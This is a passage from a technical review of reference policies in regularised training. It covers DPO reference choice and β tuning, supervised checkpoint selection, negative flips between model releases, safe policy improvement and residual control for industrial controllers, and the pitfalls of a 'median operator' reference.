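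References often favour the rejected response. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 training pairs scored by GPT-4, even a reference that had already undergone preference training did so in about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues treat the reference's margin as zero whenever it is negative. With the same supervised checkpoint of Llama 3 8B as starting point and reference, this raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. It also raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 24.3% to 28.8%. This win rate is how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. The remedy assumes that the labels are right. Where annotators chose the worse response and the reference correctly favours the better one, setting the margin to zero reinforces the annotators'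 mistake.

### Penalty strength

The best-known early test of these choices is *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). It trained two 7-billion-parameter supervised checkpoints on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral and one from the Tulu 2 project, and used each checkpoint as the reference for its own training. The usual β at the time was 0.1.

| β | Mistral win rate | Tulu 2 win rate | Pairs the Mistral policy ranks correctly |
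|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate text | 70.4% |

Both models did best with a much weaker penalty than usual, but the margin for error was small. For Tulu 2, halving the best β lowered the win rate below its pre-DPO level, and halving it again ruined the output. At low β, training changed the probabilities of a few tokens by extreme amounts. Among common tokens, it suppressed the end-of-response token most, so the answers also grew longer.

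The last column shows how much of the reference's ranking remains after training. At β = 0.1, the Mistral policy still gave the rejected response the higher probability in about half the pairs, although the reward implied by its changes from the reference ranked 72% of pairs correctly. Training had raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's in most pairs, but often not enough to reverse the checkpoint's order. Some of the apparent misranking may be due to length, since longer responses usually have a lower total probability. Better ranking also did not always mean better answers, as the policy that ranked the most pairs correctly had the lowest win rate of those trained from the same checkpoint.

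### Stronger references

The same study replaced the reference with a more capable model while keeping the same starting checkpoint. The Mistral checkpoint's best win rate rose from 16.25% to 20.25% with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, but fell to 15.37% with the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. The pattern reversed for Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2. The Llama reference raised its best win rate from 10.46% to 11.17%, and the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.85%, worse than no DPO at all. The study suggests that a reference is compatible when it is similar to the model being trained, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data.

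That explanation is based on four combinations of models. The best result, 20.25%, was also slightly below the 20.55% the reference scored by itself, so the trained model may just have become more like the reference.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, offer a cleaner test. They first run ordinary preference training on a supervised checkpoint, using either DPO or SimPO, a method that has no reference and compares responses by their average log-probability per token. Then they return to the original checkpoint and run DPO on the same data, with the trained model as the reference. The starting point stays the same, so a difference in the result must come from the reference or from the settings tuned for it. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

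| Model | DPO, own checkpoint as reference | DPO, DPO-trained reference | SimPO alone | DPO, SimPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

The new reference beat the original checkpoint in seven of eight cases. In all eight, the final model also scored higher than its reference, so copying the reference cannot fully explain the results. Extra training does not explain them either, since a second pass of ordinary DPO on the two Llama models gave win rates of 11.0% and 35.2%, both below those with the new reference.

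Pan and colleagues think the reference helps by changing which pairs count most in training. A pair gets more weight when the reference ranks it correctly by a wide margin, and a reference that has already trained on the data does this for pairs that another copy of the same model can also learn. To support this, they split UltraFeedback in half and found that a reference trained on the same half as the policy did better than one trained on the other half, by 1.0 point in one case and 0.3 in the second.

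The exception in the table shows that a more competent model is not always a better reference, even when both candidates are versions of the same model. The SimPO-trained Llama Instruct model scored 33.8% and the original checkpoint 19.0%, yet the original was the better reference.

Yuan and colleagues report a further gain from a stronger reference. When they replaced a preference-trained reference from the same model family with the supervised checkpoint, their method's win rate fell from 34.7% to 29.3% for the base version of Llama 3 8B and from 49.5% to 45.3% for the instruction-tuned version. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) recommends either a larger reference or one of the same size trained with DPO on the same data. The later experiments support stronger references from the same family. They did not retest the 2024 finding that pairing unrelated models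 does harm, so the evidence for it remains thin.

A better reference also calls for a larger β. In the 2024 study, the best β rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1.0 with a suitable stronger reference. Pan and colleagues found that it rose from 0.005 to 0.05 for the Llama base model and to 0.2 for the Qwen one. A larger β makes sense because a policy gives up less by staying near a good reference. A developer who upgrades the reference but keeps the old β may therefore miss much of the benefit.

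If the supervised checkpoint limits DPO, developers could also remove the reference, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. When *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* removed the reference from the loss and changed nothing else except β, the Mistral model's best win rate fell from 16.25% to 12.84%. SimPO, which adds a length correction and a required margin between the two responses, beat DPO in all four of Yuan and colleagues' main settings. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that methods without a reference led by two to four points in preference accuracy on one 8-billion-parameter model. On another, whose supervised checkpoint was already strong, all methods finished within 0.6 points of one another. Removing the reference seems to help when the checkpoint is weak and another part of the method serves some of the reference's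 function. Trust-region DPO keeps a reference but updates it during training.

### Which checkpoint to keep

A supervised training run produces many checkpoints, and developers commonly keep the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the one that assigns the highest probability to held-out example responses. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this checkpoint is often a poor choice for preference training. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate, but preference training needs a model that can distinguish better responses from worse ones.

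The checkpoint with the lower validation loss can be worse at ranking responses. Suppose checkpoint A gives a good response a log-probability of −100 and a bad one −97, while checkpoint B gives them −104 and −110. A has the lower validation loss because it makes the good response more likely. But A puts the bad response 3 nats above the good one, while B puts the good one 6 nats above the bad. Under the DPO optimum, the policy's margin between the two responses equals the reference's margin plus the reward gap divided by β, so B's 9-nat advantage over A in this margin would persist at any penalty strength.

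Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a measure of how far a checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective. It requires no training, so a developer can compare all the saved checkpoints before starting a preference run. They tested it on the Zephyr recipe, which trains Mistral 7B on the UltraChat conversations and then applies DPO with UltraFeedback. The selected checkpoint raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines. Because this gain is relative, a win rate of 15% would rise to about 25% at most.

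The selected checkpoint was both the starting point and the reference, so the result mixes two effects. A better starting point could raise the final score even if the reference made no difference. Separating the two effects would take four runs, one for each combination of starting point and reference from two checkpoints. Based on Pan and colleagues' results, the reference probably accounts for some of the gain, but those results cannot show how much.

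Validation loss may be a poor guide even to competence. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 supervised runs, mostly on mathematics. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last one. Choosing a checkpoint by the accuracy of its generated answers worked better than choosing by loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint.

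The last checkpoint can be a bad choice for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and found that in one set of Llama 3 8B runs, the score after supervised training explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Training for more epochs (full passes through the same examples) kept improving the supervised score but left less room for later gains. A sharp rise in validation loss, however, was a useful warning of a poor final result in these experiments.

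The findings on validation loss seem to conflict because DPO and reinforcement learning benefit from different properties in a checkpoint. DPO learns from existing preference pairs, so it helps if the model already ranks them well. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and works less well when supervised training has made them too similar. *From SFT to RL* (2026) compares the two on finding security flaws in code. More supervised training kept improving preference optimization, but GRPO scored 9.1% lower when it started from a checkpoint with five epochs of supervised training than from one with three.

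### Flaws from the supervised data

Some habits in the supervised data don't last into the final policy, even when the supervised checkpoint is the reference. Pan and colleagues' two supervised base models gave short answers, and DPO roughly doubled their average length. The reference did slow the change. In the 2024 study, the Mistral checkpoint averaged 205 tokens per answer, its best DPO version 359, and the version trained without a reference 745. Staying closer to the checkpoint's short answers probably helped here, since the version trained without a reference had a lower win rate than the DPO version.

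Habits of reasoning may be harder to undo. Kang and colleagues trained some models on only the shortest worked solutions and others on a random selection. The short solutions raised scores faster during supervised training. After reinforcement learning, however, the models trained on them did significantly worse than the others, apparently because the brief, easy examples had given them a weaker starting point.

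Invented facts can enter the same way. If an example response gives a date that the model never learned in pretraining, the model may learn to give precise dates even when it has not learned them. Whether preference training removes this habit depends on whether annotators notice the inventions. Suppose half of a checkpoint's answers to an obscure question contain an invented date. If annotators prefer the accurate answer 60% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 reduces that share to under 2%. If they cannot tell the answers apart, the share stays at half, as it did for the fabricated citations in the earlier example. Win rates would not reveal the problem, because a judge that misses the invention scores both answers alike.

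Lost variety is harder to fix than excess length, because the policy seldom produces the missing responses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares ordinary supervised training with a modified form that leaves the model's output more varied. During later reinforcement learning, the model trained with the modified form started more slowly, kept more variety throughout and finished with the higher score. The experiment changed the model that reinforcement learning started from, so it does not isolate the effect of the reference.

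*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* describes how the choice of reference can make rare behaviours harder to recover. Developers sometimes use a distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, as the reference. Distillation tends to keep common behaviours and drop rare ones, and the penalty then discourages the policy from recovering them. If a useful response has fallen from 1% to 0.001%, the reward needed to make it the policy's regular answer rises by 6.9β, and a policy that starts from the same distilled model initially samples it a thousand times less often.

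## The version already in service: previous releases and prior controllers

A developer can use the previous release of a language model as the reference when training its successor. Many users may have worked with that release every day for a year, while few ever use a supervised checkpoint. In a plant, the equivalent is the prior controller, the control program that runs the equipment until the new one takes over.

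The main reason to use a previous release or prior controller as the reference is that people already know how it behaves. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024), a study from Apple, argues that users form a mental model of what a language model can do and have to revise it after each update. Someone who has learned that an assistant reads invoices well but miscounts the rows of long tables will check only the row counts. If an update fixes the counting but makes the assistant misread invoices, that person will miss the new errors, even if there are fewer errors in total. Plant operators also learn how their controller behaves, and may know, for example, that it overshoots after a cold start and needs ten minutes of manual control.

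Using the old version as the reference helps keep this knowledge valid, because the new release inherits the habits that the reward doesn't measure. If the reference is a new supervised checkpoint, those habits come from the checkpoint instead, and users may find that the tone or layout has changed although nobody decided to change it.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how performance changed across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that prompts left unstated, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One minor GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable answers.

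### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. Average accuracy hides negative flips because improvements elsewhere cancel them out. Echterhoff's team fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 in the same way for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Llama 1 scored 72.7% and Llama 2 scored 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions went from right to wrong and about 10.4% went from wrong to right. A user switching from Llama 1 to Llama 2 would have lost about one in seven of Llama 1's correct answers.

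Published rates can't be compared directly because they use different denominators. Echterhoff and colleagues divide by all questions, which gives 10.3% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the questions that the old model got right, which would give 14.1% for the same update.

Some flips are due to chance. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Suppose two versions reliably answer the same 80% of questions correctly and guess independently on the other 20%. With four options, 3.75% of all questions will be negative flips on average, because the old model guesses right a quarter of the time and the new one then guesses wrong three-quarters of the time.

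Answers also change back and forth within a single training run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models answered 6.4% to 56.1% of questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end of training. The flip rate between two releases is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the rate between two training runs of the same release.

Negative flips still occur in recent models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests how well models judge whether a document answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better than version 3.1 overall, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. One of the two prompts tested produced far more flips than the other for nearly every model family.

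### Training a successor to stay compatible

Apple's method, MUSCLE, trains a "compatibility adapter", a small set of extra weights added to the new base model. The adapter starts as a copy of the one developers would normally train for the task, then is trained on the same data again. At each token, if the model being trained predicts the right one, the loss pulls it toward the ordinary new model. Otherwise, the loss pulls it toward the old model.

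The penalty is a KL divergence with the old model as the first argument, the reverse of the usual order, so it can be far larger for losing old behaviour than for adding new behaviour. If the successor never gives an answer that the old model gave half the time, the penalty is infinite. If it instead assigns 10% of its probability to an answer that the old model never gave, the penalty is only about 0.1 nats. The reversed order suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid losing old behaviour.

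The table gives accuracy and the share of all questions that flipped from right to wrong. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | New accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
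| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the first row it removed 40% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. About 4.2 of those points came from avoided flips, and the other 2.4 came from correctly answering more of the questions that the old model had got wrong. The paper suggests that the adapter combines knowledge from both models, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. In the last row the old model could barely do the task, and staying close to it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented hardly any flips.

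The reduction in flips also depends on where the pull toward the old model applies. On another multiple-choice test, applying it only where the old model was right removed 20% of the flips, applying it everywhere removed 26%, and applying it only where the successor was wrong removed 34%.

Other methods limit negative flips directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a new model while keeping its negative flip rate below a fixed level. This constraint lets the new model change freely wherever the old one was wrong, whereas a KL penalty also penalizes corrections. However, measuring the flip rate requires knowing the correct answers.

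That 2026 method lets a model decline unanswerable questions about images. Its reference is a checkpoint that has already learned to answer, and the new model can differ from it only by refusing, which makes the differences easy to explain to users. Developers set the refusal threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would lose on separate images. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) focuses on the margin by which the right class outscores the others, because a small change in the model can reverse a narrow lead.

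In preference training, a simpler option is to use the model from the last round as the reference for the next. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) writes this as a loss for the current preferences plus a weighted term that anchors the model to previously aligned policies. The formula is a general description, and detailed public accounts of a laboratory doing this from release to release are hard to find.

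There is some indirect evidence that using the version in service as the reference would preserve its behaviour. *CapTrack* (2026) compared ways of adapting models to law and medicine, and found that instruction fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, while DPO, which normally keeps its starting model as the reference, caused much less. The two methods also learn from different kinds of data, so the reference may not explain the difference.

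The previous release can be hard to use as a reference because a new release often has a new base model, sometimes with a different token vocabulary. A token-by-token penalty can't compare models whose vocabularies differ. Echterhoff and colleagues leave out updates that change the vocabulary, including the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The DPO experiments with mismatched references suggest that an unrelated model may be a poor choice even when the vocabulary is shared.

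### Departing only where the data allow

Prior controllers present fewer problems of this kind. Most are PID controllers, which set a valve or heater from the current error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Engineers can run the old program on any recorded situation and see exactly what it would do. Deciding when to overrule it is harder, because a learned policy may select an action that looks good only because of two lucky examples in the records.

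Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a rule for this. Their method, SPIBB, calls the old policy the baseline and proceeds in four steps:

1. Count how often the records contain each action in each situation.
2. Mark an action as uncertain if its count is below a threshold N.
3. Give every uncertain action the same probability that it had under the baseline.
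4. Give all the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest estimated return.

They illustrate the rule with four actions in one situation. The last column of the table adds the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty at β = 1, with the estimated returns as rewards.

| Action | Estimated return | Baseline | Enough data? | SPIBB | SPIBB variant | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
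| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | no | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | yes | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | no | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate but too little data to support it, so SPIBB leaves it at 20% and moves the probability from action 2 to action 3. The KL penalty does not depend on how much data supports an estimate, and it makes action 4 the most common choice. The SPIBB variant lets uncertain actions become rarer than under the baseline but never more common, so it also drops action 1.

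SPIBB comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = [ 4·Vmax / (1 − γ) ] · √( (2/N) · log( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − (estimated improvement over the baseline).

Here Vmax is the largest possible return, γ is the discount applied to future rewards, and S and A are the numbers of situations and actions. Raising N shrinks the first term but leaves fewer actions that the policy may change. The proof assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the baseline is known, and that the baseline produced the records.

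The guarantee is very loose. The first experiment is a navigation task on a grid with 25 positions and four moves. If the largest return is 1, γ is 0.95 and δ is 0.05, the first term of the bound falls to 0.1 only when the threshold N reaches about 33 million. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, where the bound is too loose to be useful, so the practical case for SPIBB depends on its measured results.

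The team repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with fresh records and looked at the worst 1% of runs as well as the average. Ordinary learning from the records beat the baseline on average but often produced disastrous policies, because even large sets of records contained some actions only once or twice. SPIBB almost always matched or beat the baseline, except in runs with a low threshold and only ten recorded trajectories. The variant, which has no guarantee, performed even better.

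In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, ordinary learning produced a policy significantly worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved on the baseline on average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also did so in the worst 10% of runs.

The same caution hurt SPIBB when the baseline was poor. In randomly generated tasks where the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best possible policy, ordinary learning was both safer and better on average, and SPIBB caught up only with larger sets of records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up that replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a gradual limit, reports better safety and average performance. No version can learn much from the log of a controller that always reacts the same way, because the log contains almost no alternatives.

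### Adding a correction to the old controller

Residual control keeps the old controller running and adds a learned correction to its output. *Residual MPC* (2025) writes the combined policy as the sum of a nominal controller and a learned residual. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the approach to robotics research, including assembly tasks where a conventional feedback controller handled most of the job and the learned correction dealt with contact between the pieces.

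If engineers cap the correction, the combined controller can move only a fixed distance from the prior controller's setting. Suppose the old controller sets a valve to 60, the best position is 70, and the correction may be at most 5. The best available setting is then 65, however large the reward for going further. If the best position were 63, the combined controller could reach it without any penalty for leaving 60. A cap also avoids the KL penalty, which is infinite when two controllers each compute one exact setting and those settings differ.

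This approach can fit into existing engineering practice. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues, 2026) describes a diesel engine's control unit that looks up the target air mass in a table engineers normally tune by hand. A learned policy adds a small correction to the target and is rewarded for reducing nitrogen oxides, soot and boost-pressure errors. After training, the engineers read off the correction at each grid point of the table, add it to the stored value, and remove the neural network.

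The result is another table that a calibration engineer can inspect. It loses a little precision because the learned correction is now stored only at the grid points. In tests on a real control unit connected to a simulated engine, the method started from a deliberately poor table and produced one close to the manufacturer's.

Kampmeier and colleagues also warn that with small corrections, training can settle on a setting that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away. If the old table is far off, they may have to repeat the whole process several times, each time correcting the already corrected table, so the limit on each step no longer limits the total change.

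Where a correction is applied also matters. If it acts directly on a valve and holds the temperature slightly below its target to save energy, a PID controller will accumulate the error and adjust the valve until it cancels the correction. Correcting the target, as in the engine project, avoids this conflict. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) also leaves the final action to a PID controller. A learned agent searches a simulated industrial process for good operating parameters, and a simple tuned controller applies them. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes two more ways to keep the PID structure. The agent can tune the controller, or the PID formula can be built into the agent's network.

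### A photobioreactor in Almería

The prior controller can also be used only to train the new one. Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, tested this on an 80-square-metre open pond of microalgae in southern Spain. Photosynthesis raises the pH by using up carbon dioxide, so the controller must inject more to hold the pH at 8. Sunlight, air injection and the water added after harvests all disturb the pH.

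The team recorded four days of operation under a proportional-integral (PI) controller. They trained a new policy on those records alone, then used it to control the real pond for eight days in June 2025, setting the injection rate every ten seconds. Each night they trained the policy further on the day's data, but for only 50 passes, compared with 4,000 in the initial training, to keep it from becoming unstable.

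The algorithm has no term that rewards imitating the PID controller or penalizes departing from it, even though the paper's title includes the words "behaviour cloning". The new policy also started from random weights. The old controller therefore only supplied the data, although those data kept training close to situations and actions that the controller had produced.

A simulation compares the controllers under identical conditions, with training data from April and a three-day test in November.

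| Controller | Accumulated pH error | Total movement of the injection rate |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 2,339 | 302 |
| Learned from PID records | 2,277 | 150 |
| Same, with nightly training | 2,162 | 140 |

Nearly all of the smoother control came from the initial training, before the policy had acted on the pond, while about two-thirds of the reduction in pH error came from the nightly updates. The policy could improve on its teacher, a PID controller, partly because it received measurements of sunlight, oxygen, air flow and added water, while the PID controller reacted only to the pH error. The journal version, *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behavior cloning* (2025), adds a comparison with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the process. The new policy's error was 6% lower than the predictive controller's.

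On the real pond, the largest deviation under the PID controller was 0.27 pH units. Under the new policy it was 0.11, excluding a sensor recalibration and two communication failures. The two controllers ran on different days, so the simulation is the fairer comparison, but the trial shows that four days of ordinary PID records were enough to start from.

### When the old version is wrong

The old version's mistakes can become part of the standard for the new one. Echterhoff and colleagues count it as a fault when an update replaces one wrong answer with another, because users may have learned to cope with the first. This is reasonable for harmless quirks, but training the new model to match the old one can also pass on the old model's biases, a risk they mention but did not test.

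Workarounds can also outlast the fault they were made for. Suppose a temperature sensor reads two degrees high, and engineers raise the target in the control program by two degrees to compensate. Years later someone replaces the sensor but forgets to undo the adjustment, so the plant runs two degrees too hot. With the narrow reference and the reward from the earlier valve example, a new controller regularized toward the old program would keep 56% of this offset, or about 1.1 degrees. If the reward did not depend on temperature, it would keep the whole offset.

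The same problem arises among users of language models. A company may have hundreds of prompts that correct for a habit of the old release, and removing the habit can break them. Keeping the habit protects those prompts but also gives people a reason to write more of them.

A previous version that worked well can become unsuitable when its use or equipment changes. A release that predates a tool gives almost no probability to calling it, so penalizing divergence from that release discourages its successor from using the tool. Kampmeier and colleagues point out that the target air mass needs recalibration whenever the engine hardware changes. In the simulated pond, the PID controller oscillated more in November than it had in April with the same settings. SPIBB does not protect against this problem, because it counts records from before the change as evidence about the plant after it.

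### Does closeness make a new version predictable?

People who know the old version can usually predict how a successor that stays close to it will behave, but it is hard for them to know when they will be wrong. A small average divergence can hide a rare change in behaviour, just as it can hide a rare reward-model exploit. For example, with an average divergence of 0.01 nats, the successor could, on one prompt in 460, always give a response that the old model gave only 1% of the time.

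Rare differences are also harder to notice. Suppose a user checks the first 100 answers from a new release and then stops. If the release fails on one request in ten that the old one handled, the user will almost certainly find out. If it fails on one in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that the user sees no failures and goes on to trust it everywhere. The release that fails less often is still better for most purposes, since it makes a hundredth as many new errors. But it may be worse for someone who would have kept checking the less reliable release and who would be seriously harmed by a single missed error.

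Sheng and Lu tested whether anything could identify negative flips in advance, using real updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They checked whether flips happen where the old model was already unsure, using a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The old model's confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on one multiple-choice benchmark, but between 0.44 and 0.64 on one set of programming problems. On those problems, knowing where the old model struggled would often not have helped users predict the flips.

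The study also tested whether new errors could be predicted from the log-ratio of the new model's probability for its answer to the old model's probability for the same answer. Averaged over the new model's own responses, this log-ratio is essentially the KL penalty per token. It scored between 0.51 and 0.65 on two mathematics benchmarks and between 0.54 and 0.80 on two small programming benchmarks. As far as the study reports, none of these updates used the old release as its reference, so the scores could differ for a successor trained that way. Still, the scores suggest that a large departure from the old model on a particular question is only a weak sign of a new error.

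A developer could keep the old model running and send it the riskiest 10% of requests. In the study's examples, this repaired up to 40% of the flips but also discarded correct answers from the new model. Only one of the three updates the study highlights had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a 164-problem benchmark. Even for that update, the researchers chose the warning signal after seeing the results.

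Rare differences are easier to watch for in a plant with residual control. The correction is a separate number at every moment, so operators can display it next to the old controller's output and set an alarm for unusual values. They can also switch it off and return to the old controller, provided it can still handle the state the correction has left the plant in.

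## The median operator as the reference

In many plants, no earlier controller makes the decisions that engineers want to automate. PID controllers hold each temperature and flow at its target, but operators choose the targets, and different operators choose different ones. The closest substitute for an earlier controller is the operators' usual behaviour, and a reference built from it is meant to capture a typical or "median" operator.

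"The median operator" can mean at least three things: the person in the middle when the plant ranks its operators by results, the median value of each setting across operators, or a statistical model fitted to all the operators' pooled actions. All three give roughly the same reference if there is one setting and the operators work alike, but they can give very different ones if there are several settings or the operators use different methods.

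### Settings that compensate for one another

A dryer might have three settings (burner temperature, air flow and drying time), each normally at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the raw material arrives damp, raising any one of them by 10 is enough to dry it. Ann raises the temperature, Ben the air flow and Carla the drying time, and all three get a dry product.

Two of the three operators leave the temperature at 50, so the median temperature is 50. Likewise, two of the three leave the air flow unchanged, and two leave the drying time unchanged. A reference policy that uses the median of each setting therefore raises none of them and produces a wet product, which none of the real operators would do.

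A reward for dryness corrects only part of this shortfall. Suppose the reference for each setting is a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the reward is −0.1 times the squared difference between the total increase and the 10 points needed, and β = 1. The regularized policy then raises each setting by about 2.4 on average, or 7.1 points in total, so the product is still too damp. Centring the reference on Ben's settings instead would avoid the shortfall.

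The mean of each setting does better in this example because it raises all three by 3.3, and the increases add up to 10. But nobody runs the dryer that way, and the mean works only if the three effects add. If extra air flow had no effect below 55, the mean would also leave the product damp.

A pooled model fails differently if it treats the settings separately. It learns that operators raise each setting a third of the time, and it samples each change independently. It therefore raises exactly one setting 44% of the time, none 30%, and two or three 26%. A model of whole combinations avoids this problem but needs more data.

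The middle-ranked operator always supplies a combination of settings that someone has actually used, but the ranking depends on the measure. Ranked by fuel use, the order might be Ann, Ben, Carla, and by product quality it might be Ben, Carla, Ann. Switching from fuel use to product quality would then move the reference from Ben's high air flow to Carla's long drying time, even though nobody has changed how they work. An operator can also have a middling average either by being unremarkable every day or by being excellent on ordinary days and handling upsets badly.

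People substitute one control for another in this way. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, describes two ways to hold a constant altitude in a flight simulator. A pilot can adjust the throttle or regularly adjust the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down. A reference that mixes the two methods may correct a loss of altitude twice or not at all.

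### Two habits at one valve

Averaging can cause trouble even for a single setting if operators have distinct habits. Suppose half of them keep a valve near 40 and half keep it near 60, each with a standard deviation of 2. The mean is 50, a position that neither group uses. That position may be harmless, or operators may avoid it because it makes the pipe vibrate.

The median is no safer, because replacing one operator can shift it sharply. If three operators prefer 40 and two prefer 60, the median is 40. If one of the three retires, the group splits evenly and the usual convention puts the median at 50. If the replacement prefers 60, the median rises to 60, which is 20 points above where it started.

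The result for a pooled model depends on the shape of the distribution that engineers assume. A single bell curve fitted to all the records peaks at 50, with a standard deviation of about 10. It puts the valve between 45 and 55 about 38% of the time, but the operators put it there less than 1% of the time. Where the reward doesn't depend on the valve position, regularizing toward this curve makes the policy favor the middle too.

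A model with two peaks represents both habits, but it can still behave unlike any operator. If it samples a position independently every ten seconds, it will switch between the two about 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift. Real operators pick one position and mostly stay there. The model can reproduce this only if its inputs include the current valve position or who is on duty.

| Meaning of "median operator" | Dryer with damp material | Valve near 40 or 60 |
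|---|---|---|
| Operator ranked in the middle | Raises one setting; which one depends on the ranking | One of the two habits |
| Median of each setting | Raises nothing | 40, 50 or 60, depending on who is on the staff |
| Pooled model, simplest form | Raises exactly one setting 44% of the time | Centred on 50 |
| Pooled model that keeps combinations and habits | Raises one setting, chosen at random | Both habits, possibly with constant switching |

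### How far operators differ in practice

These examples matter because operators at the same plant behave differently, as two studies from 2010 found. Pietila and Haavisto (2010), in *Comparison of operator performance in a mineral processing plant*, grouped records of key process variables by the operator on duty and applied the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the readings together and checks whether some groups have higher or lower ranks than chance would explain. Most of the variables differed significantly between groups, and the analysis pointed to differences in both strategy and skill.

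In *Data-based skill evaluation of human operators in process industry*, Haavisto and Remes (2010) compared five groups of operators running the same mineral process. To see how each group worked, they clustered the data and used a self-organizing map, which places similar operating conditions near one another on a two-dimensional chart. All the operators had at least some experience of the process, yet their performance varied notably.

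Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of such differences. If two crews differ by only a twentieth of a standard deviation and each has 10,000 readings, a standard test that treats the readings as independent would find a highly significant difference, about 3.5 standard errors from zero. But at one reading a minute, 10,000 readings cover only about 21 shifts, and neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so they are not independent. The crews may also have received different ore. The 2010 results are good evidence that an average over operators mixes different practices, but weaker evidence of how much metal or money the plant loses because of those differences.

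The contrast is easier to see in the laboratory, where everyone has the same task. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes six volunteers who learned to control a simulated container crane. They saw only moving columns on a screen and did not know the system was a crane. Each had 200 attempts, or roughly eight to ten hours of practice. All six eventually managed the task, but their speed, reliability and methods differed greatly. In crane control generally, some people were fast but less reliable, while others avoided strong swings and were slow but dependable. An operator with median speed may therefore not have median reliability.

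### The clean-up effect

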